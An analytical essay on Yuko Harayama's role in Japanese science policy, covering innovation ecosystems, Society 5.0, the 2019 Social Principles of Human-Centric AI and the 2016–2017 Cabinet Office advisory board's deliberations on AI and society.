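# Yuko Harayama on Japan's science and technology policy and international AI governance

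## Harayama's career and her idea of innovation

Yuko Harayama is a Japanese economist and science policy official. She took her doctorates in Geneva, taught at Tohoku University, and held senior posts in the Japanese Cabinet Office and at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris. Her views on artificial intelligence matter mostly because of the offices she held while governments were forming their own views. She sat on the council that drew up Society 5.0, Japan's official vision of a future society built on linked digital and physical systems. In 2016 and 2017 she chaired the Cabinet Office's advisory board on AI and society, and she now runs the Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a partnership of governments and experts formed in June 2020. Before working on AI, she studied how universities and companies produce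 new things, and knowing that research makes her later arguments easier to follow.

### The career by office

Harayama completed a doctorate in education in 1996 and one in economics in 1997, both at the University of Geneva. An interest in the economic value of higher education connected the two. In *Lab management and a career straddling the field and national borders*, an oral history recorded in July 2023 by RIKEN, Japan's largest research institute, she recalled that this interest led her to ask why it had to be governments that paid for research, and how that spending turned into growth. She taught at Geneva from 1998. In 2001 she moved to the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a policy institute under the Japanese ministry of the same name, and the next year Tohoku University hired her as a professor in its engineering school, in a new department of management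 science and technology.

In 2006, while still a professor, she took her first government post, serving two years on the Cabinet Office's Council for Science and Technology Policy. Several of her biographies call her an "executive member" for both this period and her later one, but she has described the first post as a side job, and her CV in *Overview of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center*, from the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), marks it as part-time. From 2010 to 2012 she took leave from Tohoku University to be deputy director of the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Industry, where she says her duties more or less amounted to promoting discussion among member countries. She returned to the Cabinet Office council full-time in March 2013 and stayed for five years. During that term the council took its present name, the Council for Science,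 Technology and Innovation (CSTI).

RIKEN made her an executive director in 2020. She was responsible for international affairs, young researchers and diversity, according to RD20's conference profile, *Dr. HARAYAMA Yuko*. She had left the position by 2 December 2022, when she spoke at a University of Tokyo event whose programme, Tokyo Forum's *HARAYAMA Yuko* (2022), described her as a former executive director.

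GPAI's ministerial council approved a Tokyo centre in December 2023, and the Japanese government set it up inside NICT with Harayama as secretary general. NICT's CV for her doesn't give the date of her appointment, but it cannot be much earlier than 2024. She still held the post in June 2026. That month she presented interview findings on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, to the partnership's plenary in Paris, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026). The centre is now called the Tokyo Centre of the GPAI Expert Community. Hiroshima University's *HARAYAMA Yuko* also lists her as a trustee of Yamaguchi University and a board member of Toray Industries, a materials manufacturer.

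The United Nations website also has a profile of her, but it is a biography that mentions no UN post. She is not on the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members began their term on 12 February 2026. The only Japanese expert listed in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, whose recommendation Jiji Press reported in *University of Tokyo's Matsuo Recommended for U.N. Panel on AI*.

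### What one council member could decide

The Japanese cabinet steers research through CSTI. *Yuko HARAYAMA*, a speaker page from the French economics conference Les Rencontres Économiques, describes CSTI as overseeing all national science and technology, formulating the basic policies and coordinating the ministries that carry them out. The prime minister chairs it, and its members are cabinet ministers and outside experts from universities and industry, including Harayama. As a full-time expert, she presumably had more of a hand in the drafting than a part-time one, but she had no ministry behind her and no budget of her own.

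The council's main product is the Basic Plan, the five-year national plan for science and technology. Its legal basis is the Science and Technology Basic Law of 1995, which gave the government formal authority in the field, and the first plan followed in 1996. A plan can reorganise universities and public institutes and set spending targets. Under the second plan, for 2001 to 2005, the government expected its own research spending to reach 1% of GDP, up from 0.70% in 1998. Plans have much less influence over companies, which perform more than 70% of Japanese research and development by expenditure, according to Harayama's *Japanese Technology Policy* (2001), a discussion paper from her time at RIETI.

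The fifth plan, for 2016 to 2020, is the one associated with her. RIETI's *Open Innovation as a Key Driver of Japan's Industrial Competitiveness (Summary)* records a keynote speech in which she presented the plan while the council was still drafting it. The plan had three pillars: creating future industries and transforming society, responding to economic and social problems, and strengthening the research base. The cabinet adopted it in January 2016. So Harayama could argue for an idea inside the council, help word it and then explain it in public, but she could not adopt it. When she says "we" about the plan, she is speaking for a committee under the prime minister.

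### From innovation system to innovation ecosystem

In Hitachi Hyoron's *Society 5.0*, an interview for Hitachi's technical journal, Harayama describes a national innovation system as a country's companies, universities and government bodies taken together, on the view that innovation comes from their interactions. She says the idea came up in the OECD's science policy work in the 1990s and took shape gradually as a correction to the linear model of innovation, in which basic research leads to applied research, then development, then a product on sale.

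Analysts can use the concept to measure how a country's research is divided among sectors. In *University-Industry Partnerships in Japan*, Masayuki Kondo does this for universities, public research institutes and industry, which he treats as the three sectors that create knowledge. He finds that American universities conduct 62.0% of their country's basic research, while Japanese universities conduct 46.5% of theirs. Public institutes are important in basic research in Japan, while in the United States they matter more for applied research.

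Harayama says that when she was involved in the OECD's Innovation Strategy, she proposed at a brainstorming meeting going one step beyond the national innovation system to the "ecosystem". This rests on her account alone, and she does not claim to have coined the word. An ecosystem connects people and organisations more loosely than a national innovation system does. If a company and a university agree on a research plan and deliver its results, she considers that just conventional collaborative research, however many organisations take part. An ecosystem depends on informal relationships between people from different fields, who come across one another and notice things they would otherwise have missed. She calls these relationships social capital, an asset that a country can build up, and thinks that building it is the key to innovation.

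She reasons that people in the same organisation tend to have similar ideas, so a new idea usually needs someone from outside. Nobody knows in advance who that will be or which conversation will matter. A roadmap lists results to reach in a certain order, so you have to know the results before you can write one. It can schedule the work on an idea that somebody already has, but not the encounter that produces the idea. (She doesn't lay the argument out in quite these steps, but the first two are hers and the rest seems to follow.) She grants that planning, following a roadmap and checking off requirements is "quite well grounded" as an approach, but says one cannot be certain it works for innovation.

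If she is right, a government can make the encounters more likely. In the RIETI keynote she said that Japanese organisations often have very weak connections with outsiders, and that the mobility of people was therefore the key to an ecosystem. She saw mobility as a means of "allowing people to be in the right place at the right moment", so that they could use their abilities fully.

### Where the idea came from

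Harayama had seen something like this herself at Stanford University, where she spent a year between her two doctorates as a visiting scholar with the economist Masahiko Aoki, who later brought her to RIETI. The exchange between the university and Silicon Valley companies struck her as far livelier than the formal university-industry links she had read about. She assumed it had a history, so she searched the university's archives and interviewed people who had helped create it. Aoki showed the resulting paper to his colleague Nathan Rosenberg, a leading economist of innovation, who told her that few people had studied the link between higher education and innovation and encouraged her to continue. She did, and RIETI's list of her publications for 2003 and 2004 includes work on cooperation between industry and universities, on whether giving national universities corporate status would reform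 them, and on Swiss biotechnology.

Her doubts about roadmaps have a different source, in Japanese history. *Japanese Technology Policy* describes in detail the "Big Projects", which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began in 1966 to develop technologies too risky and expensive for companies alone. A ministry council chose a technology after consulting industry. A ministry agency then planned the project and commissioned pieces of the research from companies, which formed a research association to coordinate them. The final stage was supposed to yield a "pre-commercial product". The state funded the work and kept the patents, but the participating companies had priority in using them. Each institution did its piece separately, and the design made no provision for researchers to work side by side.

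Harayama traces the scheme to the linear model and reports two drawbacks. Once officials had set the objectives, they found it hard to adapt them to interim results because consistency with the original plan took priority. The technologies were also hard to turn into products, especially when nobody elsewhere had tried them.

In Harayama's history, the second drawback appeared in the 1980s, when Japan no longer had a model to copy. She does not mention this condition in the later interview. During the 1960s and 1970s Japan was catching up with the United States, and by her account the participating companies did consolidate their technology and catch up in the relevant fields. This historical version of her argument is narrower than the one she gave Hitachi's journal, and probably stronger, because it allows that a roadmap can work when there is a leader to follow. Her history also weakens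 the sharp contrast between plans and encounters. She credits the research associations with giving companies a place to meet people in related fields, share ideas and form networks, which means a scheduled programme produced some of the informal contact that she would later say schedules could not supply.

At Tohoku she tried to arrange such contact on purpose. The university wanted about half of the new department's professors to come from engineering and half from fields such as economics, business and policy studies. The faculty had no common standard for a thesis, so they debated until they agreed on one. They also made it a rule that every engineering thesis would have an economics professor on its examining committee, though nobody could plan what the economist would ask.

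### How well the argument holds

Several economists' findings, presented after Harayama spoke at the RIETI symposium, are a fair first test of her idea. Ashish Arora of Duke University described a survey of American manufacturers in which 44% of the firms that had introduced a product new to the market depended on an outside source for the innovation. This is good support for looking outside the firm, but weaker support for chance encounters, because the most common outside source was customers (27%), whom a firm deals with anyway. Universities, consultants and independent inventors together accounted for 17%, though their inventions were worth more. Sadao Nagaoka of Tokyo Keizai University supported her diagnosis of Japan. He reported that Japanese inventors collaborate much less often than American ones with researchers born or based overseas and are less likely to start companies, in a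 country where people seldom change organisations.

Scott Stern of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology provided perhaps the most useful example for her, biological resource centres, which store research materials so that other scientists can check and build on earlier results. After materials were deposited, the rate of citations to the associated work rose by 122% compared with the earlier closed arrangements. No one has to predict who will use the materials or why. But a centre is a planned institution with a budget, so the example supports planning for openness rather than leaving things alone.

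Stanford is a less representative example than Harayama's account suggests. Jeffrey Furman of Boston University warned the symposium that efforts to link universities and industry tend to have skewed results, with places like Silicon Valley and Boston gaining far more than others, and that the American system is no ideal model for the world. Stanford is one of the places that gained most, so archives and interviews there can show how its links with industry arose, but not how many other universities did similar things and gained little. Furman did agree with Harayama that universities provide more benefit through general knowledge, including training and informal contact, than through the formal partnerships on which policy concentrates.

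It is hard to tell whether an ecosystem policy has worked, because if its results are unforeseeable, no one can judge it against a list of expected ones. Adam Jaffe, an economist then working in New Zealand, offered a partial solution, which was to compare people or firms that received support with similar ones that did not. New Zealand firms with research grants were almost twice as likely as similar firms without them to introduce a new good or service. The same method could in principle test a scheme for moving researchers between organisations, provided that someone collects baseline data first. Jaffe's result also suggests that ordinary public funding, the alternative to an ecosystem policy, can work rather well.

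Despite these doubts about roadmaps, Harayama spent five years on a council that writes five-year plans. In the Hitachi interview, she explains that since nobody could predict the world five years ahead, the council chose to indicate a direction for society and leave space for ideas from below. She also says there that government decree is a poor way to create a setting in which people take risks, although she had said in the keynote that the government must initiate reform. The two statements are consistent if the government's job is to remove barriers and let people find each other. Much of the draft plan fits that view, including its measures for researcher mobility, university reform and open science. The draft also called for strengthening selected "enabling technologies" on the way to an "ultra smart society". That is closer to the old practice of picking a technology and backing it,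 except that the starting point was now supposed to be the kind of society people wanted.

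## Society 5.0 and the meaning of "human-centred"

The Japanese government introduced the term Society 5.0 in the Fifth Basic Plan. The plan's outline, as Hitachi Hyoron quotes it, describes Society 5.0 as an initiative to merge physical space with cyberspace by making full use of information technology, with the goal of creating a "super smart society". In that society, people would get the goods and services they need, at the right time and in the right amount, and everyone could live an active and comfortable life regardless of age, sex, region or language. By 2019, officials were using "Society 5.0" to mean the future society itself.

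Harayama gave more down-to-earth examples in *Society 5.0: the shift from technology first to human first*, an interview with the Slovenia Times about two years after she left government. One was Japanese farming, where the average age is very high because young people leave for the cities. She said Society 5.0 would give farms data on weather, crop growth, markets and food trends, so that a young person could run one as a business and consumers could have the produce when they wanted it. She also explained the self-driving car project by the needs of older people, who stay healthier if they can get out of the house and so need safe transport.

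Society 5.0 is so named because it follows four earlier stages of society. In *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, a set of slides for a UK–Japan meeting, Harayama (2016) drew one lesson from each earlier stage and left the line for Society 5.0 blank. The lessons were sustainability from hunter-gatherers, who lived in symbiosis with nature; inclusiveness from agrarian society, where human organisation began; efficiency from industrial society, which mastered power and mass production; and the power of intellect from the information society, which raised the value of intangible assets and networks.

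The historical argument is weak. Agrarian states also had landlords and serfs, and she gives no reason for drawing inclusiveness from them rather than hierarchy. The list makes more sense as a set of values that the next society should combine.

When Hitachi's interviewer asked whether digitalisation was at the centre of Society 5.0, Harayama replied that it was "a means" and that people had to remain the central actors. She wanted planners to work out what kind of society would make people happy and give them a sense of worth before choosing technologies, whereas a programme of digitalisation starts with the technology and looks for places to install it. The difference is harder to see in the projects. Harayama's lecture slides of January 2017 list eleven systems to try out, from energy supply and road traffic to community care and hospitality, and then the databases and basic technologies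 they would need. Someone who only wanted to digitalise Japan might have drawn up much the same list. Society 5.0 has a different standard of success, though, under which a care system that worked perfectly but that nobody wanted would count as a failure.

### A direction instead of a forecast

Harayama's case for building a five-year plan around this idea rests on a complaint about the past and a doubt about the future.

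Harayama complained that technology-led innovation had made life healthier and more convenient, but had also made society more complicated and come with "an undeniable increase in inequality". She gave no figures for this and did not show that technology was the cause. Her argument may need only the weaker claim that more technology no longer reliably gives people what they want, which is roughly what she said in the Slovenian interview. She said there that better and cheaper products had brought growth in the catch-up years, but that at today's standard of living people want social value at least as much.

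In *Japan's Innovation Systems at the Crossroads*, Carraz and Harayama report that the council's executive members came to see "preparedness" for an unforeseeable near future as the plan's most fundamental challenge. An example in the paper shows what can go wrong. In the 1980s, the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation Computer Project to develop a totally new kind of computer and end IBM's supremacy. Breakthroughs in microprocessors during the project changed what people thought computing was about and made its goals obsolete.

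Japan's second Basic Plan picked four fields: life sciences, information technology, environmental sciences, and nanotechnology and materials. By the fourth plan, which followed the 2011 earthquake, the government was already organising research around problems instead of fields. Society 5.0 was therefore a less abrupt change than Harayama's talk of reversing "our way of thinking" suggests.

These are her grounds for a plan that sets a direction and leaves room for ideas from below. They support leaving room fairly well, since a country that cannot foresee which ideas will matter should let people try many. Setting a direction needs further justification, because uncertainty about the future does not settle who should choose that direction. Harayama says it should be society as a whole, "especially women, the young, and the elderly", and not just a few specialists and politicians. By her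 own account, however, the drafting began with the council's executive members, who brainstormed the guiding principles while reviewing twenty years of earlier plans and comparing other countries' policies. She told the Slovenia Times that she had chaired the committee preparing the plan. Citizens were then invited to develop a concept that had already been named. Carraz and Harayama admit that securing space for bottom-up ideas "has proven to be a big challenge".

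Harayama's admission that government decree can hardly get people to take risks applies to Society 5.0 too. She ended the January 2017 lecture by asking whether government-led innovation had reached its limits and who the real actors were. Later she said that putting Society 5.0 into practice depended less on the government than on society's acceptance of it. This is candid, but it makes the plan hard to fault, because if little changes, the government can say that society did not take up the idea.

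### A service that knows what people need

So far "human-centred" describes where planning starts, and an example can help show whether it also rules anything out. Suppose a town offers its older residents a service that arranges care, transport and shopping before they ask. To anticipate each person's needs, the operator has to know a lot about them, including their medical history, movements and purchases. Software infers their needs from this record and chooses what to offer first. Many people will take the first reasonable offer, so the order affects what they choose. An operator who wanted to save money could move residents towards the cheapest care without lying to anyone.

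Harayama knew about this problem. In the 2016 slides she called it a double-edged sword, with low-cost personalised services on one side and threats to privacy, discrimination and "loss of public anonymity" on the other. She also presented open questions from the Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society, which she was then chairing. One was whether people could accept AI ranking them, or manipulating their feelings, beliefs and behaviour, without their knowledge. Another was how to protect the freedom not to use AI at all.

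If "human-centred" just means starting from the society people want, it rules out very little in this town, because the residents want to be healthy and comfortable and the service helps. Mitsuo Wakameda of the electronics company NEC suggested a stricter test in Keio University's *How to Create a Free and Fair Society Amidst AI Networking*, a roundtable from February 2019. He argued that people will accept a technology when its use starts with them, for example when they want to prove their own skills, and will reject the same technology when others identify or score them without their knowledge. By that test, the town could run the service for residents who asked for it but could not secretly score those who declined.

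Harayama's remarks fit Wakameda's test quite well. She called human empowerment the most needed reform, and she said that a society in which people can choose how to work at different times of life "is exactly what Society 5.0 is". The official definition has no such condition. It refers to people's needs without saying who decides what those needs are.

### The Social Principles of 2019

The government came closer to defining "human-centred" in the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019). A council under Osamu Sudo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, drafted the document around three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Its seven principles cover human-centricity; education and literacy; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation.

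The human-centric principle is the most firmly worded. The use of AI must not infringe the fundamental rights that the constitution and international standards guarantee, and people must decide for themselves how to use it. The council also wanted mechanisms to keep people from depending too much on AI or using it to manipulate others' decisions. Under the heading of dignity, it rejected a society that uses AI to control behaviour "through the excessive pursuit of efficiency and convenience". The principle rules out covert steering in the town. Secret use of residents' data also seems doubtful, because the privacy principle gives individuals a substantial part in managing their data. The town could still collect detailed records, and it could steer people openly as long as nobody considered its pursuit of efficiency excessive.

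The council's minutes show how some of the qualifying words were introduced. The Cabinet Office's *第８回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018) records that at the December meeting, Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN asked his colleagues to object only to "excessive" dependence on AI, since avoiding dependence altogether was impossible. The published English version uses "overly dependent". The draft at that meeting mentioned only rights under Japan's constitution. The vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, thought this might be too narrow, and the final version added international standards.

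According to the Cabinet Office's *第６回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), the outline that officials presented in October included a line against using AI in ways that sort or divide people. The published principles omit that line and oppose "unjustified discrimination" instead. Under the final wording, a town may sort its residents by health risk if it can justify the ranking.

No one can enforce the principles directly, either. Sudo opened the December meeting by correcting a newspaper report that had linked the council's work to new legislation. He said that the principles were non-binding and that another paper's headline, about putting the use of AI ahead of regulation, reflected the council's position. When Yutaka Hatori of the Japan Medical Association asked whether a breach could bring penalties, Sudo replied that the principles were basically ideals, which he hoped others would turn into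 guidelines.

Harayama is not on the council's membership list or the attendance lists for May, October and December 2018, and her five years at the Cabinet Office had ended before the council first met. But the Cabinet Office's record of the May meeting, *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), shows that officials presented her Advisory Board's report as one of five Japanese contributions and highlighted its warning about manipulation and ranking without users' knowledge. That may have had some influence, though one council member told the anthropologist James Wright, for *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), that the members had worked by comparing and combining existing international principles. Officials also traced the phrase "human-centred AI" in the council's name to a G7 ministerial declaration of September 2017, not to Society 5.0.

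### The charge of ethics-washing

Wright accuses the Japanese government of "ethics-washing", which roughly means adopting ethical principles to put off regulation while practice stays the same. He relied on official documents and on interviews with three members of the committees that wrote the principles. His most damaging evidence comes from the Social Principles, where the council defined its goal, an "AI-Ready Society", as "a society adapted to the use of AI". Harayama had promised the opposite, that technology would be adapted to society. The council also wrote that humans must answer the question of what AI is for. Still, Wright seems to be right on this point, because the council wanted schools, companies and public institutions to change so that Japan could get the full benefit of AI.

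Wright finds the same order in the Fifth Basic Plan, which calls for ethical guidelines "as and when necessary in response to advances in leading-edge research". Japanese policy usually handles the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of a technology this way. Researchers develop the technology, and ethicists then deal with the consequences. Wright also points out that the promises are old. A 1972 Japanese plan for the information society, which Harayama numbers 4.0, already predicted a "blossoming of intellectual creativity" and a new ethics.

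The council's minutes support Wright's complaint that the principles lack force. At the first meeting, Kitano and Yutaka Matsuo, the researcher now on the UN's scientific panel, argued that principles would be pointless unless Japan won in industry. Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher at Keio University, warned against being too wary of law. He said that if something went wrong where no rules existed, the public might demand very strict ones, as had happened with drones. One of Wright's interviewees also recalled that the council dropped a proposed principle against military AI to keep international agreement possible.

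Wright adds that officials place ethical risks in an imagined future and so overlook present harms, such as discrimination against women. He cites a count by council member Arisa Ema that women made up only 13.8% of those who created the Social Principles. In October 2018, Koichi Hori, another member, had already told his colleagues that their meeting had too many men, after returning from a UNESCO panel where half the speakers and audience were women.

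Wright overreaches in places. He takes the innovation principle to promise a world that has overcome borders, race and gender, but the official English reads more like a call for people to work together across them. Three interviews are also not much evidence about the government's motives, although the principles are plainly weak whatever the motives were.

At the Keio roundtable, the moderator, constitutional scholar Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, raised a different objection. He praised the government's human-centric aims but felt that people promoting Society 5.0 had said little about harms to public space, by which he meant an inclusive space for free communication. He described Chinese cameras that identify people who ignore traffic lights and may also make people afraid to criticise the government, and Sesame Credit, which rates people on a 950-point scale. Someone with a low score may struggle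 to get a loan, a job or a plane ticket, and then falls further behind.

This objection holds even if every resident of the imaginary town signs up freely. Once the operator has a record of everyone's movements, people may hesitate to go to a protest. A definition based on what each person needs leaves out this kind of shared loss.

Harayama's statements on these points predate both criticisms. They best answer the charge of futurism, since she told the 2016 meeting that the Advisory Board was concentrating on technologies that would soon be available, "not science fiction!" On exclusion, she had asked for women and young people to take part in shaping Society 5.0, though the council that followed did poorly by that standard. On public life, she offered only the phrase about anonymity and a call for social dialogue with everyone involved. On vagueness, she and Carraz wrote that people would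 have to nurture, test and develop Society 5.0 before it could become an operational concept. She was still presenting it as a guiding principle for policy in a talk listed on *The Future of Society* (2021), an event page from the German Institute for Japanese Studies (DIJ).

Her most recent public discussion of the subject adds values that the original definition lacked. On 6 February 2025 she joined Hiroki Habuka of Kyoto University by video link for a dialogue at a symposium on generative AI organised by the newspaper company Nikkei. According to NICT's *Keynote Dialogue at the Generative AI Symposium* (2025), human well-being will continue to rest on basic human rights, democracy and sustainability, even as generative AI comes closer to human thought. This wording is NICT's summary, not a quotation from Harayama.

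Harayama had already drawn the lesson of sustainability from the first of the five societies. Rights and democracy are the additions. In the town, rights would limit what the operator could do to a resident who refused the service, and democracy would give residents a collective say in whether to have it. Harayama was more guarded in the remarks that NICT does quote. She said that too much regulation could hinder technology, while "disorderly advancement increases societal risks", so policy needed appropriate design. She gave no example of a use of generative AI that such a policy should forbid.

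## Human judgment, responsibility and risk in the 2016–2017 advisory board

Harayama had dealt with much more specific uses of AI eight years earlier, as chair of the Advisory Board. The Board met six times between May 2016 and January 2017 and concentrated on AI that already existed or would probably arrive soon. It aimed to set out the issues as different groups might see them, without having to supply the answers. According to the Cabinet Office minutes of the last meeting, Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, thought this kind of work had been possible because the Board was only a discussion group, not a formal council.

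Harayama had eleven colleagues on the Board. The technologists were Yutaka Matsuo, Toru Nishikawa of the AI company Preferred Networks, and Kazuo Hashimoto. Hashimoto, an engineer, had built AI systems since the boom of the 1980s and recalled that nobody had considered their social effects at the time. Noriko Arai was known for a program that took Japanese university entrance exams. She called it a witless machine, even though it scored in the top fifth of candidates. The other members came from law, economics, education and the social study of science.

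The Board also sought the public's views through an online questionnaire and 33 small workshops held by Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo. The workshops collected about 270 comments from 150 visitors. One visitor thought it would be sad if a self-driving car came to take you home instead of a parent.

The Cabinet Office published the Board's report on 24 March 2017. Officials wanted anyone to be able to read it in an hour or two, so they moved more than 120 pages of detail to an appendix.

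### From cases to issues

Several members thought the method was the most valuable part of the work. In the Cabinet Office minutes for October 2016, Matsuo says discussions of AI and ethics tend to be vague because anyone can comment, and Arai says that without the cases, the conclusions would look like something anybody could have written.

Officials chose four fields that were familiar to the public or in which Japanese industry was strong: mobility, manufacturing, personal services, and conversation. For each field they described a few near-future uses of AI, and members suggested what might go wrong or need deciding. The officials then put the typical suggestions in a large table, with the fields across the top and a page for each of six viewpoints. Three were the ethical, legal and social viewpoints of ELSI, which research on the human genome had made standard. The Board added research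 and development, economics because of jobs, and education because of children.

In the last step, officials read across each page, drew the same coloured border around similar worries from different fields, and wrote the common issue in a final column. On the ethics page, for example, a lender's software that scores applicants and a shopping site that profiles its customers both raised the issue of AI ranking people without their knowledge. Readers who find the general statement too abstract can go back to the cases.

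The method depends heavily on the choice of cases, and the officials admitted that theirs were not exhaustive. A problem that arises in only one field, or in none of the four, is easy to miss. In October Hashimoto noticed that the table had no page on research, and an official conceded that they had not looked at how researchers work. The English version does include a page on research.

### A self-driving car in the table

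The first case in *Common Issues*, the Cabinet Office's English version, is a car that accelerates, brakes and steers by itself, and parks safely if the driver can no longer control it. On the ethics page, the Board asked who should decide which accident the car avoids first, and whether humans should decide in advance everything it does apart from stopping. The legal question was who is responsible for a crash, and the economic question was whether insurers can keep basing premiums on the driver's age and record when the software is more often at fault.

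The education page describes drivers learning when to take control and when to leave it to the car, without trusting the car too much or rejecting it for no reason. The social question was whether anyone may force old people to use such cars because the cars are safer and more efficient. For researchers, the problem was how to deal with a hacked car, for example by cutting it off from the network or promptly stopping automatic control.

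An example in the Cabinet Office's collection of members' comments shows how hard the legal question is. A self-driving car mistakes the bag of a new snack for a child and brakes suddenly, and another car runs into it. The software had learned from data that predated the snack, so nobody was careless in the usual sense.

The Board proposed clarifying who is responsible for technologies close to use and insuring against the remaining uncertainty. Arai thought this was too quick. She said that manufacturers know in theory that such accidents will happen, and that two makers' cars may behave differently in the same situation because they learned from different data. The owner cannot know any of this, so the maker should probably be the one insured. Even then, insurance pays for the damage without settling whether it was right to sell the car. In October she had also pointed out that self-driving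 cars might save many lives overall but still kill a few people in strange ways, and that those people, unlike patients who try a new treatment, would never have accepted the risk.

Shinya Ouchi, a labour law specialist, added that the draft did not distinguish private from compulsory insurance or civil from criminal liability, and that experts would find much to criticize. Harayama agreed the passage was ambiguous and promised to revise it, but she said the technical questions probably had no clear answer and the Board was only discussing which approaches to consider.

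### The balance between human and AI decisions

The first ethical issue in the final column is the balance between human decisions and those based on AI. The Board thought that AI could make decisions faster, more accurate and less prejudiced. It wanted the balance to depend on the situation and on what is being judged, but gave no rule for setting it.

At the last meeting, Hashimoto objected to the draft's reliance on transparency, which meant that people could trace how a program had reached its result. He said that a list of probability calculations might not count as an explanation to society. He was worried about autonomous systems that act on their own decisions, learn from the results, share what they have learned with other systems and draw on further knowledge over the internet. Such a system could learn faster than its designers had ever imagined, and then nobody could trace how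 it reached its results. He was not very worried about programs that take in data and return a judgment.

Harayama replied that, in the report, AI would not make every decision and people would use it as one aid to judgment. The message was to consider the balance between humans and AI in the final decision. She said that being able to trace the computation was also desirable, but that there was no complete solution for social decisions in the broad sense. She believed the report already covered his point, but offered to check the wording.

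Her reply works for a doctor who reads a program's diagnosis and then decides what to do. It doesn't really address Hashimoto's case, in which the system acts without waiting for anyone. She did not say that a human must always have the last word, and no human could have it in a car about to crash. Any human judgment has to come earlier, when engineers choose how the car will behave and officials decide whether to allow it on the road. This is a reasonable way to understand the "balance", but it assumes that the car still behaves as it did when officials approved it, which may not be true if cars keep learning from one another.

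Arai replied to Hashimoto that a company could not be expected to foresee what would happen once its product was connected to everything else, and that this needed separate research. She may have been right about what is fair to companies, but her reply left the Board with no answer for the systems that worried Hashimoto most.

Harayama had touched on one possible answer two months earlier, in her slides for the UK–Japan meeting, where she put the question of "off switches" under the limits of automated decision making. People can stop a system without understanding it if they notice something is wrong and can do without it for a while. The slide has only the phrase, with no view on who should control the switch.

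### The freedom not to use AI

At the October meeting, an official credited Harayama with another idea in the draft, that people should be free to accept or refuse AI, and that those who accept it and later change their minds should be able to have their information deleted. The Board adopted the freedom to choose in cautious terms. It said that society could not force people to use AI, and it wanted users and non-users to keep talking to avoid conflict.

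Arai explained that AI companies sell mostly to other businesses, which build the software into their own products, so a patient may not know whether AI contributed to a diagnosis. People cannot refuse AI if they don't know it is being used. The Board asked whether the use of AI should always be made explicit, but left the question open. One member suggested designing the default settings for people who have never heard of the option to refuse.

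Refusing can also put people at a disadvantage. In one of the table's examples, a borrower who withholds personal data may lose access to credit. In another, shared rides become so popular in a town that ordinary taxis become scarce or expensive. Old people without smartphones, who were supposed to benefit most from shared rides, would then pay more for taxis.

Deleting personal data had little legal support. Shimpo told the Board that neither Japan's existing privacy law nor the amended version about to take effect contained a right to be forgotten. Members had also noticed that one person's medical or financial records can reveal much about their relatives, so someone who refuses AI may still be exposed through a relative who accepts it.

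The Board's own interest in the "risk of not using" AI conflicts with the freedom to decline it. One comment compares AI with testing donated blood for HIV, which was once impossible but which no hospital could now omit. If AI diagnosis becomes that reliable, a doctor who declines to use it may be negligent, and the patient's safety will have to take priority over the doctor's freedom. The patient's freedom to decline AI is easier to defend, but it requires someone to maintain a decent alternative, and the Board did not say who would pay for that.

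### Concerns in place of proposals

Arisa Ema objected in October that the draft went straight to the end state, in which machines have taken over certain tasks, and left out the confusion before it. Harayama agreed. She said the hardest part of such a change is the time before things settle into a new equilibrium, and that the next technology now arrives before that happens, so the transition never ends.

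This is one of her more interesting remarks, and the Board did not make full use of it. The published table refers to a "transition phase" in which the economy may be inefficient and unemployment may exist alongside labour shortages, which suggests that the difficulties are temporary. If Harayama was right, a worker who retrains once may have to do so again before the first retraining has proved worthwhile, and liability rules will keep falling behind the cars. Ouchi drew a similar practical conclusion at the last meeting. He favoured AI but wanted the government to base its employment policy on a fairly pessimistic scenario.

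Masazumi Wakatabe, an economist, suggested in October closing the report with a list of tasks for the government. In January he said that it should contain at least some policy proposals on which members agreed, with employment as the obvious candidate. Harayama answered that it was difficult to make specific proposals to ministries at that stage, because the ministries had reached different points in their own discussions and some Board members were already taking part in those. She preferred to describe what a policy would have to take into account, above all where several policies affect one another.

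Her reasons were sensible for a group with no power over any ministry, but no one can later check whether a concern was carried out. The Board did go slightly beyond concerns by recommending that education and employment policy be combined, as Ouchi had asked. An education ministry programme on AI and society also had some money for further work. It had received 67 proposals and chosen eleven, including projects by Ema and Shimpo, and the official in charge thought it could take up the Board's suggestions.

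Ema told the October meeting that discussions abroad covered technology with both civilian and military uses, and that Japan's did not. Officials had recorded her earlier comment on the subject as a remark about fields where progress was hard to expect on economic grounds, which she described as a soft way of putting it. She said the worst thing was not to discuss the subject. Harayama replied that she had seen nothing substantial on it in other countries' documents either, though people there did consider it important. She called it very delicate and thought the report might at least record that someone had raised it.

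In January Ema tried again, proposing a line on uses that designers do not intend. Harayama called the subject unfinished homework that the Board ought to have discussed, and said she would consider stating that it had not been able to. None of the published report's headings mentions military use. At the same meeting, Matsuo pointed out a wider gap, saying that people who work on cybersecurity start by assuming that somebody is malicious, whereas the Board had never decided whether to assume this.

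### Will AI surpass humans?

The Board kept the fear that AI might destroy humanity out of its main argument. In October, Wakatabe mentioned Skynet, the computer that tries to do this in the *Terminator* films, and said that such stories did make people anxious. Harayama explained that she and the officials were planning a separate box, which she compared to adding a little seasoning, so that nobody would think the Board had simply ignored science fiction. The box would describe what people were saying and how specialists regarded it, including the parts the specialists thought not worth discussing.

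The two-page box in the published report is titled "Will AI surpass humans?" Its premises are that existing AI cannot set its own objectives and that extending existing methods such as machine learning is unlikely to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Board concluded that AI was quite unlikely to threaten human survival in the coming decades. It added that realistic discussion and discussion of the worst case, however improbable, were both legitimate, and that people would need to work out how the two should relate.

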